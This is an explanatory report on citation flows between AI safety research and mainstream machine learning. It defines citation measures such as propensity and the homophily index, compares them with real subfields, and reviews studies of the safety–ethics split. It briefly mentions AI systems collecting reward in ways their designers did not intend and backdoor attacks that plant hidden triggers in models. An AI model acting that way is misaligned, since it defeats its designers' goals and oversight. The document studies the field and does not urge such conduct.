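# Citation flows between AI safety research and mainstream machine learning

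## What does it mean to say that AI safety research is isolated?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of it deals with systems already in use, such as an image classifier that misreads a road sign, and some with the possibility that people could lose control of systems nobody has built yet. Nearly all present-day AI comes from the wider discipline of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Safety researchers and machine-learning researchers study the same kind of system, often the same models, but critics of the safety field, and a fair number of people inside it, say that safety authors cite one another and everyone else ignores them.

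Researchers have not settled the boundaries of the AI safety field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simplest definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They observe that many researchers and organisations in the field do not talk as though they accept this definition. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for the whole effort, including company procedures and government standards, and "alignment" for the technical problem within it of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values, even in the worst case and under deliberate attack.

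Navaie also gives a reason the two groups might drift apart without any ill will. Mainstream researchers mostly try to show what a system can do, and they report its average performance, while alignment researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time is excellent by the mainstream standard, but an alignment researcher is more interested in the remaining 0.1%. Because they want such different evidence, the two groups may well find each other's papers irrelevant.

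Still, several lines of work belong to both AI safety and mainstream machine learning. Robustness research aims to keep models reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research aims to explain how a trained model works inside. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model is trained with the predicted score as its reward. Some researchers work on these topics mainly because they worry about catastrophe, and others have no interest in it. "AI safety paper" therefore has no fixed meaning in citation research. Each study sets its own rule for which papers count as AI safety, and "mainstream machine learning" means the research that falls outside that class.

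### Where the two groups publish

Machine learning research is published mainly at conferences, which fill the role that journals fill in most sciences. Authors submit a full paper, a few reviewers judge it, and the conference publishes what they accept. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Most authors also post their manuscripts as preprints on arXiv, a public repository that does no peer review, so posting a preprint does not mark anyone as an outsider. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI remarks that people have usually already seen the big conference papers on Twitter.

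Safety researchers use the same outlets as other machine learning researchers, but for a long time they had no conference of their own. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that in 2021 the field met at workshops, which are small specialist sessions, attached to NeurIPS, ICML and the general AI conference AAAI. The field did have two websites. LessWrong is a discussion forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members are strongly interested in reasoning well and in the dangers of advanced AI, and the Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot. The Alignment Forum's founders considered the older way of founding a field, with a journal or a conference, but judged that a website would give faster and more thorough review.

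Membership in the Alignment Forum depends on reputation. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a guide for newcomers, estimated that about 50 to 100 members could post there directly, drawn from laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI, a few research institutes, and their collaborators. It advised everyone else to begin on LessWrong. According to Transformer, newcomers must win the trust of existing members, and a paid job in alignment is not enough. Posts on either site get comments and votes, often within hours, but no journal or conference referee reviews them.

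AI companies also publish on their own websites, and they do not publish some of what they learn. The newsletter Transformer reports that publication rules tightened around 2022, when OpenAI and DeepMind began to commercialise their products. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts. Nobody can cite a result that a company has withheld, even if it strongly shapes the work of people who know about it.

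### What a citation records

A citation is an entry in a paper's reference list that points to another work. It is an out-citation for the citing paper and an in-citation for the cited work. Databases hold many millions of citations, so they are among the easiest evidence to obtain on who reads whom.

Citation counts are also a blunt measure because all citations count equally, whatever their purpose. An author may cite a paper to credit an idea, to identify the method or dataset used in an experiment, to dispute a result, or as a courtesy to a possible reviewer. A safety paper that briefly cites the standard mainstream optimisation algorithm it used to train a model adds as much to the count as one that spends ten pages discussing a mainstream argument.

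Citation counts also miss much of what researchers read. *EIS V*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post by the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper, argues that two influential articles by safety-motivated researchers dealt with a problem academics had studied for years under another name. One of the articles mentioned the academic work without citing any of it, and Casper believes both sets of authors knew it existed. In citation data, this looks the same as not knowing about the work. Counts can also overstate reading, since a reference doesn't prove that anyone read the cited paper.

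### One word, two claims

The statement that AI safety research is isolated combines two claims. The first is that safety authors do not read mainstream papers, which should show up as few citations from safety papers to mainstream ones. The second is that mainstream authors do not read safety papers, which should show up as few citations in the other direction.

AI safety research can be isolated because it rarely cites mainstream machine learning or because mainstream machine learning rarely cites it, and either can happen without the other. A safety group might build every experiment on published NeurIPS methods and cite them, yet never be cited outside the field. Another might invent a training trick on a forum and cite only its friends' posts, while every machine-learning laboratory adopts the trick and cites it. These problems need largely different remedies. Safety researchers can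 fix their own neglect of mainstream work by reading it. Mainstream researchers may neglect safety work because of where it is published, how it is written, or prejudice, or because it does not deserve attention.

Mainstream authors will seldom cite a very small field, even if they are open to its work, because it has few papers to cite. Raw citation counts therefore need to be corrected for field size before they can be used to measure isolation. Citations are also evidence only of intellectual isolation, since a community whose members share offices and funders and socialize together could still read very widely.

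### Who says the field is isolated

Social researchers more readily describe the field as a separate community than as an ignored one. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy call it an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They trace it to effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the available time and money), longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future), and the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). They examine how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They also discuss its funding at length, particularly the large sums that the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency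 exchange, promised in 2022 before the exchange went bankrupt.

Their account fits only half of the popular charge, because Ahmed's group worries that the community's members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations and now influence all three, which is close to the opposite of being ignored. The venue of their paper also doesn't suggest that they see the mainstream as a healthy norm. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the two scholars who introduced that issue as arguing that a small set of industrialists limits what can be said in mainstream computer science.

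Transformer more bluntly describes a community that neither reads mainstream work nor is read by the mainstream. It calls this a "parallel universe for knowledge creation", in which young researchers find training, funding and readers without leaving the community. It reports complaints from academics in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) that newcomers to interpretability avoid mainstream venues and rediscover old methods. It also quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. The same article contains evidence that the dismissal is fading. Saphra calls safety a very hot topic among students, and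 applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

The part of the charge about funders is also dated. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has provided more than $205 million since January 2024, according to the newsletter *Transformer*, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. But according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data-based history of the field posted on LessWrong, government funding overtook philanthropic funding in about 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union began to pay for safety work.

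Within interpretability, academics and safety researchers have both described a split. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a "separate, parallel" community that grew up beside the older one in natural language processing. Casper, a safety researcher, says he has often heard colleagues tell junior researchers to spend little time on the existing literature and start projects instead.

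### The quarrel over publishing

Safety researchers have argued among themselves about this isolation, mostly over whether to send their work to mainstream conferences. Krueger, who thinks they should, described in his 2023 post *Publish or perish* how he had urged researchers outside academia to write up their results for machine-learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pressed the point, they said that they did not know how to write such papers, and finally that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger concluded that funders should make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read. He also suspected, in what he called a cynical view, that staying unpublished protects a research area from competitors.

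In a footnote to the post, Krueger distinguishes three safety communities: academics, researchers at the companies that build large models, and everybody else, including large contingents from the forums and effective altruism. His complaint was only about the third, so a citation study that pools all three would not test it.

One commenter on the post, who had worked full-time on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it, disagreed. He argued that for some projects, publishing at conferences would cut the useful research by half or more. He thought ideas would reach the mainstream anyway through safety-minded academics and curious outsiders who learn the jargon. He also doubted that peer-reviewed papers get much attention, because authors had told him that he might be the first person to read their paper closely, apart from collaborators and referees. Another commenter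 answered that publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who weigh only their own costs will publish too little. This commenter added that some of them will mistake their work for progress when a referee would quickly show that it duplicates older work.

The first commenter seems too hopeful about academic reading habits. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, another post from inside the community, warns that academics will mostly read papers that are at least on arXiv. In the discussion of Krueger's post, one participant who accepted the forum researchers' stated reasons still conceded that someone who leaves an idea on LessWrong will get fewer citations for it and may see somebody else take it. If so, a low count of in-citations reflects the choice of outlet as well as the mainstream's lack of interest, and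 citation counts alone cannot separate the two.

### The case for continuity

Other researchers think that the picture of a separate field is wrong, or at least that it describes only part of safety research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that safety research grows naturally out of ordinary engineering and machine learning, and that tying it to existential risk shuts out people who do safety work for other reasons. To support this, they conducted a systematic review. They searched two large databases of scholarly literature, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 more by following citations from eleven known papers. They kept 383 after discarding papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive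 or were too narrow in application.

They mapped which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of these papers and found four clusters, each of which they match to an older tradition. Concerns about people and society correspond to aviation and medicine, which have long tried to protect the public. Safe reinforcement learning corresponds to control theory, which deals with systems that must stay within limits. Supervised learning corresponds to reliability engineering, which deals with performance under noise, and adversarial attacks correspond to cybersecurity. The most common risk in their collection was data with noise and outliers, a familiar problem in statistics.

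The review shows that the two fields share subject matter, but not that their researchers read each other's work. Two groups can work on one problem for years without citing each other, as Casper alleges has happened in interpretability. The search terms also skew the result, because "robust" brings in a large body of mainstream work on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for certain communities, while Ahmed's group put the forums near the centre of their account. The two teams are largely describing different people, and both descriptions may be accurate.

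A rougher version of the continuity argument has circulated among effective altruists. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* starts from the observation that the movement's own safety effort is small even compared with a single academic subfield. It argues that ordinary work on AI capabilities overlaps with work on short-term safety, which in turn overlaps with long-term safety, so academics in neighbouring areas contribute to the long-term problem whether or not they call their work safety. The post estimates that their contribution is at least of the same order as the movement's own, with high confidence that it is notable but low confidence in the numbers. One commenter replied that he would much rather have the last ten years of the movement's safety work than everyone else's.

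That commenter was judging the worth of the work, which citation counts cannot measure. They can show who cites whom, but only after someone has decided which papers are safety research and which are mainstream, and the result depends heavily on that decision. For example, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list among their representative safety contributions a paper on using human feedback to make language models follow instructions. If that paper is classed as AI safety, every mainstream article that cites it is evidence that the mainstream reads safety research, but if it is classed as mainstream, the same citations show only the mainstream citing itself.

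## How are citations between fields measured, and what figure would show isolation?

To measure citations between AI safety and mainstream machine learning, a researcher collects a set of papers, assigns each one to a field, and counts the citations from each field to every other. The counts depend a good deal on how the papers were collected. Even with a fixed set of papers, choosing what to compare the counts with is harder than counting, because the same counts can make a field look isolated or ordinary depending on the comparison.

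An invented corpus of 1,000 papers, 50 on AI safety and 950 mainstream, helps illustrate the definitions. Each paper cites 20 others in the corpus, so the safety papers make 1,000 citations, 400 to other safety papers and 600 to mainstream ones. The mainstream papers make 19,000 citations, 380 of them to safety papers.

### Five measures

The out-citation share is the part of one field's citations that goes to another field:

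out-citation share (A to B) = citations from A to B ÷ all citations that A makes

Safety papers send 600 of their 1,000 citations to the mainstream, which is an out-citation share of 60%. The in-citation share describes the receiving end:

in-citation share (A from B) = citations from B to A ÷ all citations that A receives

Safety papers receive 400 citations from one another and 380 from the mainstream, so the mainstream supplies 380 out of 780, or 49%. The within-field share is a field's out-citation share to itself:

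within-field share (A) = citations from A to A ÷ all citations that A makes

It comes to 40% for safety and 98% for the mainstream. The 98% looks alarming, but 95% of the papers in the corpus are mainstream, and an author who picked references by lottery would still send 95% of them there. Propensity allows for this by dividing the share by the cited field's part of the corpus:

propensity (A to B) = out-citation share (A to B) ÷ B's part of the corpus

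A propensity of 1 is what random citation would produce, and a lower value means that papers in A cite B less than expected from B's size. Mainstream papers send 2% of their citations to safety, which makes up 5% of the corpus, so their propensity to cite safety is 2% divided by 5%, or 0.4. Safety papers send 40% of their citations to other safety papers, so their propensity to cite their own field is 8.

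The homophily index also corrects for size, but by subtraction:

homophily index (A) = (within-field share − A's part of the corpus) ÷ (1 − A's part of the corpus)

The sociologist James Coleman proposed the index in 1958 to measure homophily, the tendency to form links with one's own kind. It equals 0 for a field that cites at random and 1 for a field that cites only itself. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (Bramoullé, Currarini and colleagues, 2012) explains the divisor as the largest excess over chance that a field of that size could have, which puts large and small fields on one scale. For the invented safety field, the index is (0.40 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.37.

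*Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) describes citing behaviour that would produce the index exactly. An author chooses a paper from their own field with some fixed probability, and otherwise chooses at random from the whole corpus, including their own field. An index of 0.37 therefore corresponds to authors who reserve 37% of their references for their own field and choose the other 63% at random. Real authors don't choose references this way, but the model makes the index easier to interpret.

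*Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a survey, lists at least fifteen other measures. One, the E-I index, compares links that leave a group with links that stay inside it, on a scale from −1 (all inside) to +1 (all outside). For citations, this is the within-field share on a different scale, and it does not adjust for the field's size.

### How inward-looking are ordinary branches of machine learning?

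A figure for AI safety means little without figures for other fields. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most convenient comparison figures. It introduces SciTraj, a corpus of 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in three communities. Natural language processing accounts for 41.3% of the papers, drawn from the ACL conferences and several related venues. Computer vision accounts for 30.0%, and machine learning, drawn entirely from NeurIPS, for 28.7%.

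Software inferred SciTraj's 573,126 main links, which are not citations, either from sentences in which authors state a claim or a limitation or from the similarity of two abstracts. As a check, the team looked up the papers' reference lists in Semantic Scholar, a free database of research papers. It had references for 21,633 papers, and the team kept the 138,049 references that pointed to other papers in the corpus.

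The table gives the propensities for these real citations in 2022–2024. The share in front of each propensity is that propensity multiplied by the cited field's fraction of the corpus. The entry from language to machine learning follows from the rest of its row, because the shares in each row add up to 100%.

| Citing field | To language | To machine learning | To vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 82% (1.99) | 16% (about 0.56) | 2% (0.06) |
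| Machine learning | 16% (0.38) | 65% (2.26) | 19% (0.65) |
| Vision | 5% (0.11) | 32% (1.12) | 64% (2.12) |

All three branches cite themselves at roughly twice the rate expected by chance. By this measure, called propensity, machine learning is the most inward-looking and language the least. The homophily index instead ranks language highest at 0.70, followed by machine learning at 0.51 and vision at 0.48. Language papers send 82% of their citations to one another, the highest share of the three. But language is also the largest field in the corpus, which raises the rate expected by chance and so lowers its propensity.

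The figure of 1.12 from vision to machine learning contradicts Muntakim and colleagues' statement that citation across disciplines is "below chance for every pair", which they repeat for all six pairs in their conclusion. The statement is true of the inferred links, where vision to machine learning is 0.86, but not of the real citations, as they acknowledge in their cross-check. Vision researchers cite NeurIPS papers slightly more than the size of that group would predict, while machine-learning researchers cite vision papers at only 0.65 times the predicted rate. Citation can be this lopsided even between fields that nobody would call isolated from each other, probably because vision researchers need general methods more than the people who invent those methods need vision papers.

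Citations in a larger corpus are similarly lopsided. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared observed with expected citations among five subfields, using 106,622 papers published at 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The ratio of observed to expected citations was 1.1 from vision to machine learning, the only flow between subfields clearly above the random level, and 0.3 or less from machine learning to every other subfield. Over the period, the ratio toward machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 for vision and from 0.6 to 1.1 for language.

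Li and colleagues' ratios within subfields are much higher than SciTraj's, at 5.3 for vision, 4.6 for language, and 4.4 for web and information retrieval, but the two measures are not comparable. Li and colleagues compute the expected count from the number of papers in the citing field, while SciTraj's propensity uses the number of citations the field actually makes. Under their method, citing the corpus heavily therefore raises all of a field's ratios. Vision makes up 27% of their corpus, so by SciTraj's definition its propensity toward itself could not exceed 3.7, even if vision papers cited only each other.

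Two features of SciTraj limit how far its figures generalize. The team aimed for about 1,500 papers per field per year, so the size of each field's part of the corpus reflects the sampling plan, not the field's true size. The median paper also has only four references inside the corpus. The calculation leaves out everything else it cites, including ICML and ICLR papers, textbooks and work in statistics, so the 82% for language is a share of only the references inside the corpus.

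### Why a small field looks extreme

No field can send more than 100% of its citations to itself, so its propensity toward itself cannot exceed 1 divided by its share of the corpus. In SciTraj, this ceiling is 2.4 for language and 3.5 for machine learning. For a field with 5% of the papers, it is 20. AI safety will be a small part of nearly any corpus that also contains mainstream machine learning, so its propensity toward itself will nearly always be large.

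The invented safety authors send 60% of their citations outside their field, while the NeurIPS authors send 35%. Propensity alone would make safety look far more closed, at 8 for the invented field and 2.26 for machine learning. The homophily index gives the same order as the shares, at 0.37 for the invented field and 0.51 for machine learning.

Real fields behave in the same way. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026) used a language model to sort 7,285 biology papers on simulating populations of individual cells, animals or people into ecology, epidemiology, oncology and a remainder. Oncology has 347 of the papers, just under 5%, and 69% of its citations go to other oncology papers. Ecology has half the papers and a within-field share of 83%. These figures give very different propensities, about 14.5 for oncology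 and 1.7 for ecology, but nearly equal homophily indices of 0.67 and 0.66.

In one pair of physics fields, the smaller field really is more inward, but by far less than propensity implies. Bramoullé and colleagues analysed 207,912 papers published in American Physical Society journals from 1985 to 2003. They looked at what they call random citations, those that an author could not have found in the reference list of another cited paper. Plasma and gas physics had 2% of the papers and a within-field share of 43%. The electronic side of condensed-matter physics had 32% of the papers and a within-field share of 49%. From these rounded figures, propensity is about 21 for plasma physics and 1.5 for condensed matter.

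| Field | Corpus | Part of corpus | Within-field share | Propensity to itself | Ceiling | Homophily index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Muntakim and colleagues | 41.3% | 82% | 1.99 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| Machine learning | Muntakim and colleagues | 28.7% | 65% | 2.26 | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| Vision | Muntakim and colleagues | 30.0% | 64% | 2.12 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| Ecology | Pugh and colleagues | 50% | 83% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
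| Oncology | Pugh and colleagues | 4.8% | 69% | 14.5 | 21 | 0.67 |
| Condensed matter (electronic) | Bramoullé and colleagues | 32% | 49% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.26 |
| Nuclear physics | Bramoullé and colleagues | 8% | 69% | 8.6 | 12.5 | 0.67 |
| Plasma and gas physics | Bramoullé and colleagues | 2% | 43% | about 21 | 50 | 0.42 |
| Invented safety field | (invented) | 5% | 40% | 8 | 20 | 0.37 |

The homophily index errs in the opposite direction. According to *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, it overstates homophily for a majority group and understates it for a minority when both groups form links at the same rate. For example, one field might have 5% of the papers in a corpus and another 95%. If authors in both fields are five times as likely to cite a given paper from their own field as a given paper from the other, the small field has a within-field share of 21% and an index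 of 0.17, while the large field has a share of 99% and an index of 0.79.

An index of 0.37 for a small field may hide a strong preference for its own papers. In the invented corpus, a safety author is about 12.7 times as likely to cite a given safety paper as a given mainstream one. The same ratio for machine learning in SciTraj is 4.6. Whether the invented field is isolated depends on what isolation means. If it means that safety authors do not read mainstream work, the better measure is the 60% of their citations that go there, since authors can strongly prefer their own speciality and still read widely elsewhere. For a small field, reporting only the index makes the field look more open than it is, while reporting only propensity makes it look less open. It is safest to report both, along with the plain share of citations and the field's share of the corpus.

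### What happens when the whole reference list counts

SciTraj's figures cover only citations within a closed set of papers. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) measured citations between language research and the whole scientific literature. They matched about 77,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, to a Semantic Scholar collection of 209 million papers and 2.5 billion citations. A classifier that reads titles and abstracts had sorted the collection into 23 broad fields, such as medicine, law and computer science, with 86% accuracy. The matched data contained 3.1 million citations from language papers and 1.8 million citations to them.

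Computer science receives 81.8% of the out-citations and supplies 79.4% of the in-citations. Linguistics receives 7.6% of the out-citations, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Computer science's share of out-citations rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020, and its share of in-citations rose from about 64% to about 81% over the same years.

The within-field share measures insularity most directly. In 1980, 5% of citations from language papers went to other language papers. The share reached 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020, and by 2022 it equalled the average of the 23 broad fields. Because Wahle and colleagues count a paper as language research only if it is in the Anthology, they treat 40% as a lower bound.

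In SciTraj, by contrast, 82% of language papers' citations go to other language papers. The years and venues differ a little, but most of the gap must come from the denominator. SciTraj divides by the citations that stay inside three sets of conference papers, while Wahle and colleagues divide by everything a language paper cites, roughly 40 references a paper. Whether a field "mostly cites itself" can therefore depend on which denominator is used, even for the same papers.

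Counting whole reference lists also makes propensity useless. Language papers are about 0.04% of the 209 million papers in the collection, so a within-field share of 40% corresponds to a propensity of around 1,100. Over the whole literature, the homophily index is almost the same as the plain within-field share, here 0.40, because the chance share it subtracts is close to zero.

Wahle and colleagues compare language research with other fields instead of with the lottery baseline. One measure is the share of language papers' citations that go to a given field, minus the average share that the 23 fields give it. By this measure, language papers cite computer science 73.9 percentage points more than average and psychology 5 points less, though psychology is among the outside fields they cite most. Another measure, the Citation Field Diversity Index, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares going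 to each field. It is 0 if every citation goes to one field and approaches 1 as citations spread evenly over many. For language research, the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, while the average for outgoing citations across all fields rose slowly.

The paper presents these findings as a serious criticism of its own field. It concedes that language research was tiny in the 1980s, which probably explains part of the low starting point, since a field with few papers cannot cite itself much. Growth alone would then raise the within-field share, even if researchers became no more narrow-minded. The paper responds that other fields have also grown without showing this trend, which is a fair reply, though few of those fields can have started as small. AI safety is also young and growing, so a rising within-field share there could likewise reflect either growth or narrow-mindedness.

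Their breakdown by speciality may be the most useful part for judging a field the size of AI safety. It covers subfields of language research, which they identify by common word pairs in paper titles. In machine translation, 65.7% of citations go to other machine-translation papers. The equivalent figures are 49.6% for summarisation, 47.4% for sentiment analysis (software that detects opinions in text), 16.5% for applications and 6.1% for ethics. Specialities within one discipline can thus differ tenfold, and almost any single percentage for AI safety would fall within that range.

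### A few papers can carry the average

Citations are concentrated on a small number of papers. In the physics data of Bramoullé and colleagues, the average paper received about 7 citations, 42.8% of papers received none, and one received 952. Li and colleagues find the same pattern in every subfield of AI that they study. The most cited paper in their database, "Attention Is All You Need", had more than 20,000 citations there.

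This matters most for the claim that the mainstream ignores safety research. In the invented corpus, mainstream papers cite safety papers 380 times and the propensity is 0.4. If 300 of those citations go to one famous safety paper, the other 49 papers share 80, and their propensity is about 0.09. The average makes it look as though the mainstream cites safety research at a moderate rate, when it cites one paper heavily and the others rarely.

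Out-citations have the opposite problem, since long papers can dominate the total. Suppose nine safety papers each have 10 references, 9 of them to safety work, and a tenth paper, a survey, has 300 references, 30 of them to safety work. Pooling all 390 references gives a within-field share of 28%, while averaging the ten papers' own shares gives 82%. Both calculations are correct, but only the 82% describes the typical author. Studies of AI safety need to state which of the two they report, and for in-citations they should repeat the calculation without the few most cited papers. The number of safety papers with at least one mainstream citation is also useful.

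### New papers have had no time

Papers take time to collect citations. Li and colleagues measured how long papers from leading AI conferences took to reach 25 citations, counting only those that did. The average fell from about 1,150 days in the early 2000s to about 700 days, which is still nearly two years. In their data, total citation counts peak in 2020 and then decline. They suggest that the pandemic may have contributed, but also point out that papers from after 2020 had not had time to collect citations.

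Papers gain citations as they age, so a field whose papers are mostly recent will look neglected beside one whose papers are older. Comparing safety papers with mainstream papers of the same age reduces this problem, as does counting only the citations that each paper gains within a fixed period after publication. Even then, a young field will seem a little more closed than the same field ten years later, because Bramoullé and colleagues found that a paper's first citations come more from its own field than later ones do. The within-field share falls by an average of about 2.5 percentage points between a paper's first citation and its hundredth, and much faster in some subfields of physics.

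The baseline also depends on when papers were published. The lottery assumes that an author can pick any paper in the corpus, but authors can't cite papers that don't exist yet. To account for this, Pugh and colleagues left every citation in place, shuffled the field labels among papers published in the same year, and recalculated the within-field shares, repeating the process 1,000 times. The shuffled shares for ecology were mostly between 58% and 65%, well above its 50% share of the corpus, because ecologists wrote most of the early papers. Using the middle of that range as the chance level lowers ecology's homophily index from 0.66 to about 0.56.

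For a fast-growing field, the correction raises the measured propensity. If safety papers are 5% of a corpus but only 2% of the papers old enough for the average author to cite, a within-field share of 40% gives a propensity of 20 instead of 8. The homophily index rises only from 0.37 to 0.39. This stability is a practical reason to prefer the index when a field is small and new.

### Which figures would count as isolation?

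Specialists cite their own speciality, so a within-field citation share above chance is not evidence of isolation. In the shuffling experiment, none of the 1,000 rounds produced a within-field share as high as the real one for any subfield, and all three branches in SciTraj cite themselves at about double the chance rate. To count as isolated, AI safety would have to be more closed than ordinary branches of machine learning are toward one another.

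Few researchers have named a threshold for isolation. Hélène Draux of the research-data company Digital Science offers an informal one in *Fragmentation of AI research*, which mapped citations among 172 fields for 2014–2023. Draux called computational chemistry "far removed" from AI and machine learning because less than 10% of the publications it cites belong to either. This measure is a share of outgoing citations, with no correction for field size. It suits whole reference lists, where the share expected by chance would be low.

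The first claim to test is that safety authors do not read mainstream work. The index for a corpus of safety and mainstream machine-learning papers can be compared with the indices of 0.48 to 0.70 in SciTraj for vision, machine learning and language research. An index above 0.70 would make AI safety more inward than language research, the most inward of the three. For a field with 5% of the papers, that would require more than about 72% of its citations to go to its own papers. An index below about 0.5 would make safety about as open as vision and machine learning, or more open. Anything in between would be hard to interpret, especially because the index tends to be low for small fields.

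When a study counts whole reference lists, the benchmarks become the within-field shares of the average broad field (40%) and machine translation (66%). A within-field share of 40% or 50% would then be unremarkable, but one above two-thirds would be a sign of isolation, as would an out-citation share to mainstream machine learning below Draux's 10%.

The claim that the mainstream does not read safety research should be tested by measuring the mainstream's propensity to cite safety papers. In SciTraj, machine-learning authors cite vision at 0.65 and language at 0.38, which are normal rates between neighbouring branches. Language and vision rarely cite each other, at 0.06 and 0.11. A propensity of about 0.1 or less would therefore count as isolation. If safety papers were 5% of the corpus, at most 5 in every 1,000 mainstream citations would go to them at that level, compared with 50 if citations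 were random and about 20 at the rate at which machine learning cites language.

The in-citation share is a poor substitute for propensity because the mainstream is so large that it can supply much of a small field's citations even when it rarely cites that field. In the invented corpus, the mainstream supplies 70% of safety's in-citations if it cites safety at the chance rate, 49% at 0.4 times that rate (a propensity of 0.4) and 19% at a propensity of 0.1. The share also depends on how often safety papers cite one another, so it can fall without any change in how the mainstream cites safety work.

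Citation figures in both directions need to be checked for the effects of paper age and famous papers before they mean much. If a propensity rises above 0.1 only because of one or two famous papers, the mainstream still ignores the field's ordinary work.

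## Have existing studies already shown that AI safety is insular?

Two recent studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, which examines the harm that AI systems already do to people, such as unfair treatment by hiring software, and asks who should answer for it. One found that over 80% of collaborations stay inside a group, and the other classed 95.4% of papers as "disengaged" from the other field. Neither study compares AI safety with mainstream machine learning or measures how many citations pass between fields, so these figures don't show whether AI safety is insulated from mainstream machine learning.

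### The split between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be catastrophic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into five technical problems, one of which is that systems may collect their reward in ways their designers did not intend. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and focuses on fairness, accountability and transparency. Ethics researchers complain that focusing on remote catastrophes diverts money and talent from people who are suffering now. Safety researchers complain in turn that critiques of whole social systems give engineers little they can build into a model.

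Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found a split between AI ethics and AI safety in the vocabulary of 3,555 papers. Only the ethics papers covered racial disparity and how people can contest automated decisions, while only the safety papers covered catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in a model. Both groups covered how AI can learn human values, how to explain what models do, and how to govern AI.

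AI safety's distance from AI ethics is a poor guide to its distance from machine learning. A safety paper on adversarial attacks, for example, may be quite useful to someone who builds image classifiers even if it is of little use to a scholar of discrimination.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Four cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover language research. The other three are AIES and FAccT, on the ethics and social effects of AI, and SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They then searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "interpretability", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "human rights", which left 11,831 papers. Finally, they used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify these papers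 by title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 whose main topic it classified as safety or ethics.

The study classified papers as safety or ethics by their keywords alone. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609). Before the analysis, it excluded the other 94% of the original collection, which contained nearly all the mainstream research. A safety researcher who wrote nine papers on image recognition with mainstream colleagues and two on safety would appear in the data with only the two safety papers and none of those colleagues.

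Of the 6,442 papers, 4,981 appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language conferences. The other 1,461, or 23%, came from three specialised conferences, nearly all from AIES and FAccT. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they have not been peer-reviewed, and their corpus also excludes company reports and forum posts. It therefore cannot show much about researchers who do not publish at conferences, the group critics most often call isolated.

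The analysis covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the corpus and links two authors if they wrote a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% connect two safety authors or two ethics authors. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% connect two safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%.

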